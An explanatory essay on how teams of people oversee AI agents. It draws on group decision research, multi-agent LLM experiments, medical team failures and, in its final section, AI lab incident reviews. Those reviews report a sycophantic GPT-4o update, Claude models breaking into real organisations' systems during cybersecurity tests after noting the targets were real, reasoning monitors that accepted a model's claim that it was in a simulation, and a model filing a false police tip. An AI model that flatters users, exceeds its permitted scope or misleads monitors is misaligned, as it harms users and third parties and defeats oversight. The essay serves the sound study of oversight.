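Nicholson and colleagues tried a gentler way of getting groups to reconsider. After a group had chosen a candidate for a university post, its members imagined that the appointment had gone badly and listed reasons why. In their second study, with 75 groups of four students in England and Portugal, 59 groups first chose a weaker candidate. Of those, 10 of the 33 that did the exercise then switched to the best candidate, compared with none of the 26 that did a word task instead.

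The comparison leaves out the 16 groups that had chosen correctly to begin with, so it may make the exercise look more useful than it is. In the first study, which had no control group, 18 of the 31 groups that had the right answer abandoned it after the exercise, while only 11 groups switched from a wrong answer to the right one. Imagining failure may simply make people give up whatever they have chosen. If an oversight team did the exercise each time it decided to let an agent run, it would probably pause the agent more often, both when it should and when it shouldn't. That may be worthwhile where a needless pause does little harm.

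### Groups of language models

Organisations increasingly run AI agents in groups too, and these can fail in a similar way. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. In one of them, four agents must decide where people should go in an emergency. All four know that West City and East Town are ready to receive people, and that a mudslide blocks the trails to North Hill. The remaining facts are split up:

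- One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City.
- Another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.
- A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- The last knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two together rule out the tunnel, so North Hill is the right choice. As with p and q, each fact is much less alarming without the other fact in its pair.

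Across 15 models, groups of agents gave the right answer 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks. The human groups' accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion therefore closed about 54% of the gap between accuracy before discussion and accuracy with all the facts for the human groups, and 31% for GPT-4.1.

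These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well score higher, but a stronger model doesn't necessarily make a better group. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned well alone did not do much better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini, and neither a model's size nor its individual accuracy reliably predicted group results. *Consilience* (2026) still calls existing methods for running groups of models only a partial solution.

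Li and colleagues then changed how the agents communicated, using 18 of the tasks:

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Free discussion, with an extra agent that summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent disclosed everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the structured exchange, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, each summarised the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. General instructions helped much less. On the three tasks that people also tried, GPT-4.1 groups reached 37% when their instructions explained that members held different facts, and 47% when the instructions told them to share everything. Stasser and Titus had also warned their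 students about such differences, but this didn't help much.

Full disclosure almost solved the problem for the models, but many people fail even after seeing every fact. The models mainly had trouble getting the facts into the discussion. People also have trouble changing their minds after hearing them. A human director who has already decided to let the agent run might read notices of both p and q and still not pause it. The plan of agreed notices may also help with this, since it makes the notices harder for the director to explain away.

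Adding members does not replace better communication. Li and colleagues found that discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three agents but by less than one point in groups of seven, although they tested most group sizes on only a few tasks.

### Two people watching the same machine

Organisations often add a second person to do the same check as the first, to counter automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines this bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It can lead people to miss a problem that the system doesn't flag (an omission error) or to follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it (a commission error).

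Automated aids are often useful. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports that people with an aid responded correctly to about 89% of events when the aid made no error, compared with 84% for people without one. But the aid also led people to miss events that it failed to flag.

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation didn't indicate (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is discouraging for oversight, because one of an overseer's main jobs is to catch harmful actions that set off no alarm.

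It is surprising that crews did no better than individuals. If one person misses a problem with probability 0.2, two people who watch equally carefully and independently should both miss it with probability 0.2² = 0.04. A pair might lose this whole advantage because each person is less attentive when the other is there and misses the problem with probability √0.2 ≈ 0.45. Or both might be watching the same display, so that when it shows nothing wrong, neither sees anything wrong. Comparing crews with individuals doesn't show which of these happened. The difference matters to an employer, because making people more diligent won't help much if they all depend on the same faulty display.

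Psychologists call the loss of effort social loafing. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* says it occurs in activities such as tug of war, where members share responsibility for failure and nobody can single one out. The paper also describes a problem unrelated to effort. Making visual judgments together helped pairs whose members were about equally good at the task, but hurt pairs in which one member was much better than the other. So a weak second checker can do harm if the two have to agree on an answer.

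Gaube and colleagues found a risk of this kind without running an experiment. They tested their oversight framework by filling in a template for four uses of AI, including hiring. The template records what each overseer can do, has the authority to do and must do, and when they should intervene. In the hiring case, it showed that the organisation had formally appointed two overseers in a way that might lead each to leave problems to the other. Gaube and colleagues concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions and that the overseers needed to be accountable. Because they reviewed the arrangement only on paper, their work shows that such a gap is possible and easy to overlook, but not how often overseers actually leave problems to each other.

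Accountability may help only if people feel it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who themselves reported feeling accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison only after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

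The team needs both the engineer and the liaison because they hold different pieces, whereas only one of two people doing the same check has to succeed. If each person independently does their part with probability 0.8, at least one of two checkers succeeds with probability 0.96, but two people who must both contribute succeed with probability 0.64. If each person's probability drops to 0.6, these figures fall to 0.84 and 0.36, so slacking does more damage in a team that depends on every member. Members should also be less tempted to slack when nobody else can supply their piece, but only if they realise this. An engineer who assumes that the liaison also reads the logs will feel as replaceable as a second checker. Telling members who holds which piece could therefore reduce loafing as well as bring out more facts.

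If the engineer and the liaison can each pause the agent without the other's agreement, both are responsible for a missed pause under Mohsen and Naumov's definition, but this doesn't ensure that either is watching the agent.

### From groups of students to standing teams

None of these experiments put a human team in charge of an AI agent. Most of the hidden-profile groups were students who met once, had little at stake and faced a task designed to mislead them. Stasser and Titus call it the worst of all possible cases when every member's facts favour the same wrong option. Their 18% success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a real oversight team would succeed. Often the facts that everyone knows favour the right option, and a team that follows its first impression does no harm.

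Members of a standing team also know one another. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, reports an experiment in which groups tried to identify a culprit from a set of clues. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups in which all or most of the members knew each other did better when members held different clues. The familiar groups pooled their information, while the strangers tended to combine opinions they already had. This is more encouraging for colleagues who work together every week than for a team that an organisation assembles during an incident.

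In other respects, the task is easier in the laboratory than in the workplace. The researchers gave each group enough facts to find the right answer, whereas a real team may lack one that it needs. The groups also knew they had a decision to make, and they met to make it. The engineer and the liaison may have no meeting planned on the day the agent starts writing to the database, and neither has an obvious reason to call one.

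## What do errors in medical teams show?

Hospitals routinely divide what an overseer needs among several people. A consultant, the senior doctor, decides on a patient's treatment. A specialist may be the only person in the building who can carry out a certain procedure, and a nurse or relative has often spent far more time with the patient than either doctor. In England and Wales, every admitted patient has a named consultant who is responsible for them, while a whole team does the work and checks it (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, *'Team-in-the-loop'*, 2023).

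Medicine is also the best-studied case of this kind of division. Surgical teams perform similar operations thousands of times, hospitals record deaths and complications, and coroners and courts examine what went wrong. Unlike most students in hidden-profile experiments, the members of these teams are trained, differ in rank and have a lot at stake.

### Elaine Bromiley's operation

On 29 March 2005, Elaine Bromiley, a healthy 37-year-old, went to an independent clinic for routine sinus surgery. After she died, her husband Martin asked the clinic for a review, and it commissioned one that was not meant to assign blame. Harmer (2005) published the findings as *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley*. Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot, later corrected the timeline using evidence from the inquest and wrote about the case for the air-safety magazine HindSight (2017).

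A consultant anaesthetist put Elaine Bromiley to sleep at 8.35 a.m. and tried to fit a laryngeal mask, which keeps the airway open, but her jaw was too tense. Four minutes later her blood oxygen level had dropped to 40%, and anything below 90% is critical. The anaesthetist and a senior assistant called for help, and within a few minutes a second anaesthetist, the surgeon, another assistant and two nurses had joined them.

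The consultants kept trying to pass a breathing tube into her windpipe (intubation). After ten minutes they were in an emergency that anaesthetists call "can't intubate, can't ventilate". There are guidelines for this emergency, and the only option left was to open her windpipe through the front of the neck.

The senior assistant had already asked a colleague to fetch the instruments for this. The colleague announced that they were available, but the doctors took no notice. One of the nurses saw Elaine Bromiley's colour and vital signs and booked a bed in intensive care. According to Campbell (2016), in *Accidents will happen*, the consultants considered both steps over-reactions, and the nurse cancelled the bed. The doctors kept trying to intubate Bromiley for about another 15 minutes. She suffered brain damage and died 13 days later.

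Harmer found that the consultants had spent too long on intubation and seemed "oblivious to the passing of time". Given their skills, opening the windpipe "would have been very easy", and the theatre staff all seemed surprised that nobody did it. In terms of the four conditions, the team looked roughly like this:

| | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
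| The two anaesthetists | Yes | No, they lost track of time and of the alternatives | Doubtful, they were fixated on intubation | Yes |
| The surgeon | Yes, with over 30 years' experience | Apparently not | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes |
| The assistants and nurses | No, they could prepare the procedure but not perform it | Largely yes | Yes, they fetched the instruments and booked the bed | Yes |

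Every column has at least one yes, so the team passes the weak test. It had an advantage over the engineer, the liaison and the director, because nobody needed to combine two facts. The assistants and nurses generally knew both what was happening and what had to happen next. The team still failed, so it isn't enough for each condition to be met by at least one member.

One of the nurses announced the instruments, and everyone could see the patient's colour and the monitors, but the staff had no way to make the doctors take notice. At the inquest they said that they "didn't know how to broach the subject". Telling people something when they aren't listening is close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

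The extra consultants didn't help much either. The second anaesthetist had additional training in difficult airways but joined in the same attempts as the first. This was somewhat like the two-person crews who missed as many problems as people working alone. The team members also disagreed about who was in charge.

Harmer suggests creating an atmosphere in which any member of staff feels comfortable making suggestions and, in an emergency, having one designated person keep records and call out the elapsed time. The timekeeper seems the more promising idea to test against this case, because someone whose job is to call out the time can speak up without first deciding that a consultant is wrong.

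The case is limited as evidence because what the staff knew is reconstructed from interviews and testimony given after everyone had learned the outcome, and Harmer could not interview the surgeon. Harmer also writes that nobody can be certain a different response would have saved the patient. Still, the consultants were probably not unusual. Martin Bromiley reports in HindSight that nearly all clinicians who review the case say they would have acted differently, but that most do what the consultants did when they face the emergency in a simulator.

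### How information goes missing

Lingard, Espin and colleagues (2004), in *Communication Failures in the Operating Room*, measured how often ordinary communication goes wrong. Observers spent 90 hours watching 48 operations and noted 421 exchanges between members of the surgical teams. They classed 129 of these, or 31%, as failures, some of them for more than one reason:

- In 46% of the failures, the timing was bad.
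- In 36%, the content was missing or inaccurate.
- In 24%, the exchange left the issue unresolved.
- In 21%, someone who needed to be there was absent.

About a third of the failures had an effect the observers could see, mostly delays, tension or wasted effort rather than injuries. The observers were in the room, so the findings don't depend on what people remembered or chose to report. But the observers had to judge what counted as a failure, and people may talk differently when someone is taking notes.

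In the calculation of lost reports, a message either reached the director or didn't. The most common failure in these operating rooms was a message that arrived at the wrong time. In one example, the operation had been under way for over an hour when a surgeon asked whether the patient had received antibiotics, which work best if given shortly before the first cut. Similarly, a liaison who mentions at the weekly meeting that a database is live may be too late to save it.

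In *Patterns of Communication Breakdowns Resulting in Injury to Surgical Patients*, Greenberg, Regenbogen and colleagues (2007) reviewed 444 malpractice claims from four American insurers and found 60 in which poor communication had contributed to a patient's serious injury. These cases involved 81 separate breakdowns. Nearly all occurred in spoken communication, and almost two thirds involved one speaker and one listener. In about half, nobody passed the information on, and in most of the others the listener misunderstood it. In a typical case, a trainee failed to tell the senior surgeon about a critical change in a patient's condition.

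A difference in status played a part in 74% of the breakdowns, and uncertainty about who was responsible for what in 73%. But much of the conversation in a hospital takes place between people of different rank, so a difference in status might be about as common in exchanges that go well. The claims contain no successful exchanges for comparison. They also leave out patients who recovered despite a breakdown or never sued.

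Experiments can supply the missing comparison. *Decision Making of Clinical Teams* (Christensen, Larson and colleagues, 2000) reports one in which the members of small medical teams watched different versions of a videotaped interview with a patient, and each team then gave a diagnosis. Some facts were in every version and others in only one. The results were similar to those from the student groups, so medical training evidently doesn't remove the problem. Teams were more likely to discuss facts that everyone had seen, and they made more wrong diagnoses when the case was a hidden profile.

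In a related experiment, Larson, Christensen and colleagues found that the teams' leaders repeated more of the case information than the other members did, and that as the discussion went on, they repeated more of the facts that only one person had known at first. So even a leader who had none of these facts at first can help by keeping a colleague's fact in the conversation until the others have taken it into account. The director could do the same for the engineer, but only if the engineer has mentioned p.

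### Scripts for handovers and operations

If people leave things out when they choose what to say, a script might help. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested one at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. It governed the conversation in which a junior doctor going off duty hands over patients to the next. The name of the programme, I-PASS, lists the steps:

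- **I**llness severity: how sick the patient is.
- **P**atient summary: what has happened so far and what the plan is.
- **A**ction list: what the incoming doctor has to do.
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency planning: what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- **S**ynthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

The researchers compared about six months before the change with six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The handovers took no longer than before.

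The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain some of this. That is less likely because the doctors who classified the suspected errors didn't know which period each came from, and because unpreventable harm hardly changed, though it would be expected to fall if the patients had simply been less ill. But the programme also included workshops, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the effect of the script alone is unknown.

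The last two steps address problems the three colleagues have. In contingency planning, the sender says in advance which future observation would matter, so the receiver doesn't have to work it out. If somebody had told the engineer, "if the agent ever writes to this database, call the liaison", p would have stood out at once. The synthesis lets the sender hear whether the receiver has understood the message. Nobody checked this when the assistant announced the instruments in Elaine Bromiley's operating theatre.

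Surgical checklists apply a similar idea to a whole team. Lingard and colleagues, quoted in *Making theory explicit*, suggested adapting the checklist that aircrews use before a flight. The World Health Organization's version requires a surgical team to stop three times. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each say what they are worried about. This gives nurses a turn to speak without interrupting anyone.

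Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and deaths fell by almost half (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*). Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly whether they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before 101 Ontario hospitals adopted one with the three months after, and found no significant change in deaths (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*). Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design in two Norwegian hospitals (*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*). Surgical specialties introduced the checklist one after another in random order, so those still waiting served as a comparison.

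| | Operations before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 2,212 and 2,263 | No clear change overall | 19.9% to 11.5% |

The Ontario study was large enough to find an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals. If deaths in Ontario had fallen by the same proportion, the rate would have dropped to about 0.38%, with nearly 300 fewer deaths among the operations in the second period. Some of the eight hospitals were in poor countries and may have had more room to improve. Researchers also worked with the teams there as they learned to use the checklist, whereas staff at a hospital that has to report its compliance can tick the boxes without any real conversation.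 The Ontario records can't show how teams used the list, but *Surgical team communication and intraoperative errors* notes that surgical teams in general often apply it inconsistently.

Even where checklists work, it's hard to say how much of the benefit comes from sharing knowledge. One item is a check that the patient has had antibiotics, and this could prevent infections even if nobody in the room learned anything else. An organisation that introduces a form for its AI oversight team should probably expect the form itself to help less than whatever gets people to use it properly.

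### Speaking up to a senior

In an emergency, someone junior may have to contradict someone senior on the spot, because there is seldom time to wait for the next handover or checklist. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making It Safe*, surveyed staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns. Doctors felt safer speaking their minds than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. The differences were smaller in units whose leaders invited and appreciated other people's contributions. The survey measured how people felt, so it doesn't show what they would have done in an emergency.

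Teaching people to speak up seems to be hard. Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, randomly assigned practising anaesthetists to take a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. The simulation included several moments when they should have challenged a colleague. Those who had already taken the workshop spoke up no more than the others. The participants were fully qualified specialists, who presumably have less to fear from a surgeon than a nurse does.

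Speaking up can also damage a team's communication. *Nurses' perceptions and experiences of communication in the operating theatre* cites the public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where many patients had died. Communication in the unit was already strained, and it got worse after an anaesthetist spoke out about what was happening in theatre.

Most team failures may happen even though someone spoke up. Aviation has for decades trained crews to challenge their captains, and flight recorders preserve what crews said. *Safety Voice and Safety Listening During Aviation Accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed 172 transcripts from accidents and found that a crew member had raised a safety concern in all but two. The sample includes only accidents, so it can't show how often a warning prevents one. But it suggests that many accidents happen after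 someone has spoken up, as Elaine Bromiley's death did. For the three colleagues, this puts more of the burden on the director, because an engineer with the courage to report p achieves nothing if the director has stopped listening.

### A way around the person in charge

Another option is to let people go to somebody else. In 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills fell off her bike, injured her pancreas and developed sepsis in hospital. Her parents' worries about her condition got no response. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents campaigned for what is now called Martha's Rule, which the National Health Service (NHS) has been introducing in English hospitals since 2024. It has three parts:

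- Staff ask patients at least once a day how they are feeling and whether they are getting better or worse, and act on the answers.
- Any member of staff can call for a review by a different team if they think that a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.
- Patients, families and carers can make the same call.

The rule reduces what a caller has to know. A mother only has to notice that her child is getting worse and that the staff aren't responding, without recognising sepsis or knowing how to treat it. She doesn't need the power to change the treatment either, because the call brings somebody who can. The engineer who sees an odd database write can't tell whether the agent should be paused, but could easily tell that someone should investigate.

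NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives detailed figures for the period from September 2024 to March 2026:

| Who called | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Families and carers | 9,682 | 2,814 (29%) |
| Patients | 1,862 | 369 (20%) |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 (60%) |
| Total | 13,481 | 4,336 (32%) |

Of the calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. Together, these 2,504 calls made up 19% of the total. Most of the remaining calls were still useful, since many uncovered late medication, delayed tests or poor communication. But a hospital that uses the rule has to accept several reviews for each one that changes the treatment of a patient who is getting worse. This is reasonable for the same reason it was reasonable for the director to pause on a single alarming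 report when a needless pause did little harm.

Hospitals already use early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature, to decide when a patient needs urgent attention. From June 2025, NHS England compared these scores with the calls. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration, and in 81% of those cases the score would not have triggered a review. More than two thirds of these patients then received a transfer or a change in treatment. So callers seem to notice things that the measurements miss. But the comparison can't show that callers are better judges than the scores, because it mostly leaves out patients whose score triggered a review, who get attention without anyone needing to call.

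Unlike a helpline, the daily question doesn't rely on anyone to start the conversation. It prompted 448 of the calls about acute deterioration, and 80% of these led to a transfer or a change in treatment. The engineer could similarly benefit from someone asking each day whether the agent has done anything unexpected.

Perhaps the most revealing calls came from staff. In 1,153 cases, a staff member correctly believed that a patient was deteriorating and still felt the need to go around the team in charge. In NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), Martha Mills's parents describe these calls as clear evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' resistance to challenge affect hospital care every day. The calls may also show that knowledgeable people will use a route to authority if there is one.

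Use of Martha's Rule has kept growing. According to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026), people had made more than 19,000 calls by the end of July 2026, including a record 1,678 that month. The NHS plans to extend the rule to all accident and emergency departments by March 2028, after a pilot in seven hospital trusts that led to 69 calls and needed no extra clinical staff. The government extended the rule to maternity care in June 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026).

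None of this shows how many lives the rule has saved, because there is no comparison group and some patients would have received the same treatment a little later without a call. An interim evaluation at three hospitals, summarised by NHS England, found that patients, families and staff felt the rule gave them more of a voice. But in a survey for the evaluation, only 32% of the public had heard of it, so someone with vital information may not know that there is a number to call. People with a higher education were four times as likely as others to know about the rule, and people who were isolated, had trouble reading or spoke little English faced extra barriers.

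A helpline can also become less useful to the people it was meant for as more people hear about it. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse describes a local helpline that for years received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people who were really worried about a patient. As the national scheme became better known, more people called about complaints and waiting times. Such calls could crowd out the serious ones, or staff could begin to expect a complaint whenever the phone rings.

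### AI in a team that already has overseers

An AI system introduced in a hospital joins a team whose members already oversee one another. A 2022 position paper, *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight*, criticized theories of human oversight for largely neglecting hierarchical teams and assuming a lone decision-maker. Morgan and colleagues take up this problem by applying a method from the political economist Elinor Ostrom to clinical teams. Ostrom studied institutions by asking which rules people actually follow, written or not. Morgan and colleagues use her method to ask what AI might change in those teams.

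Some rules determine who holds which position. Data specialists could question an AI system alongside the doctors, but a 2022 report for the NHS found few of them in senior posts and none taking part in high-level decisions. They were often paid on the administrative staff scale, which made it hard to keep them. So hospitals may be putting data specialists in the same position as the engineer, who understands the system but has little say in how others use it.

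Other rules govern how people enter the profession. Doctors learn to check others' work by first doing it themselves under supervision. If an AI system takes over the tasks that junior doctors used to practise on, the next generation of consultants may be less able to tell when the system is wrong. A hospital wouldn't notice this in the year it introduced the system, because its experienced doctors would still be there.

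Information also flows by informal rules. Senior doctors question juniors closely to find out how sure they are and why they recommend a treatment. This questioning is an important part of oversight, although harsh questioning can make juniors reluctant to challenge their seniors. A team may cut the exchange short if it defers to an AI recommendation before anyone has asked for reasons. Morgan and colleagues draw mostly on existing literature and present this as a high-level example that needs empirical research, so these are well-informed predictions rather than findings. Despite the paper's title, the definition of oversight they use still requires that "the person making the decisions" has enough information when it is time to intervene.

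Clinical teams also differ from teams that oversee AI agents in ways that limit the comparison. The emergency in Elaine Bromiley's operating theatre had a name and a set of guidelines, and anyone with clinical training could see that she was in danger. An agent writing to a live database can look exactly like one writing to a test copy. Nurses and surgeons share a good deal of training, while the liaison may have no idea what a log contains. An agent can also do a lot of damage before a review team arrives.

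The three colleagues have an easier task than a surgical team in one respect, though, because an AI agent can often be stopped for ten minutes and restarted with little harm. A nurse who suspects that a patient's windpipe must be opened can't take that drastic step provisionally while the consultants decide. Where pausing the agent would do little harm, the organisation could give the engineer and the liaison both the right to call for a review and a button that pauses the agent until the reviewer has looked.

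## What do reviews of incidents at AI laboratories show?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published reviews of cases in which their models did something they shouldn't have. These cases are closer to the three-person example than hospital cases are, because the people were supervising AI systems. The reviews often describe what people noticed and decided but rarely name anyone, so working out who met which condition takes some inference.

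### Testers who felt that something was off

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Like p and q, the changes did harm only in combination. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

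Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour, and safety tests that could block a release. It also gave the model to a small number of users and had experienced staff talk to it at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". The automated tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

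People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the testers didn't name it, and some were more worried about tone and style. No test before the launch measured sycophancy. The company also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The decision-makers had to choose between favourable results from users and a vague feeling among colleagues, and they chose to rely on the user results. OpenAI now describes that decision as "the wrong call".

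The people who approved the launch had the authority. The technical insight seems to have been split between the testers, who had noticed a symptom, and the researchers studying emotional reliance, who were probably best placed to interpret it. The relevant context was that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and OpenAI admits that it hadn't made this use a primary focus.

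OpenAI describes weighing the testers' concern against the other results, so the concern did reach the decision-makers. But the testers and the researchers seem not to have had a conversation that could have turned "slightly off" into a specific warning about vulnerable users. This is an inference, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the two groups talked, or whether the researchers would have recognised the problem if they had.

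The user trial was probably also a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, in such trials, and it had just trained the model to earn them. A model trained to please raters will tend to do well when more people rate it, just as two people watching the same faulty display will miss the same problem. This explanation is also inferred, since OpenAI says only that the trial lacked the right signals.

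OpenAI finished releasing the model to the public on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch, as safety problems already could. This would apply even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was people's impressions. A tester's concern would now count even if the tester couldn't identify the problem. But OpenAI didn't give testers a veto or say how much unease would be enough to stop a launch.

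That is a hard question, because testers may often feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the harmful updates and 30% of the harmless ones. When they feel uneasy, the probability that the update is harmful is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 0.23.

The review gives no real numbers, but with the invented ones used here, more than three quarters of the launches that OpenAI blocked on this basis would have been harmless. The rule could still be sensible, since delaying a change to a chatbot's personality does little damage.

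### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well it can break into computer systems. Some of these tests take place in simulated networks built by an outside partner, Irregular. In 2026, the instructions given to Claude in several tests wrongly stated that it had no internet access. In some runs, the models then broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

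Anthropic writes that neither company knew the configuration was wrong until late July, and blames a "misunderstanding" between them. Perhaps each relied on the other to make sure the networks were closed, but Anthropic doesn't say what either believed or whose job it was to check.

If its account is right, the two companies were worse off than the engineer and the liaison, who had distributed knowledge of "p and q". Sharing what people already knew would not have revealed the open connection, because nobody had tested it, but it might have helped by showing that the test had not been done.

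The evidence was in the transcripts, the records of what each model wrote and did. In all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real system, and the attack continued. Anyone who had read this would have known that the test was not offline. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, using automated tools. The biggest gap in oversight was in tests run by outside partners. As with Dr N.'s forgotten paper, the information was available, but nobody stopped the tests until someone looked at it.

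On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test, which prompted Anthropic to act quickly. Anthropic began a review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day after finding suspicious transcripts. It had identified three incidents by 24 July, and it told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

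Anyone who read the transcripts could evidently get the tests stopped within hours. The company had the power to intervene and apparently the will, but for months it lacked epistemic access.

### A January incident found in August

The July review covered 141,006 test runs but missed an incident from January. In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic explains that it had searched the runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and discovered a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

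Besides hurry and volume, mistaken beliefs about which tests had internet access may help explain why the search left out those transcripts. Such beliefs were the original problem, and a search that starts from them can repeat the mistake. This is an inference, since Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the omission. The next search relied less on such beliefs because it looked in the transcripts themselves for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses.

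That search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and nothing else as serious. About one in 1.3 million of the reviewed transcripts belonged to an incident. No group of people could have read that many transcripts, so the overseers depended on an AI model to find out what other AI models had done.

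This dependence has its own risks. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that block dangerous actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. But a group of monitors that examine a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted that claim.

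People can also receive a correct warning and dismiss it. Anthropic uses automated tools to check the tasks it trains its models on, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the tools' flags as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in use. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing new tasks faster than it could vet them. It now plans to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag and to have the people who build the tasks help make the checks more precise. The reviewers had the authority to act on the flags, but they may have lacked time or the context that a task's builder could have given them.

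Anthropic now asks outside partners that run tests to verify before every test that the network is closed. Partners must also have a monitor that ends the test and alerts a person if the model leaves its permitted area. Neither measure depends on someone first suspecting a misunderstanding.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

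Most of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police probably passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a report by the news site TechCrunch that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, Anthropic discovered it after 18 September, and the call followed within 19 days.

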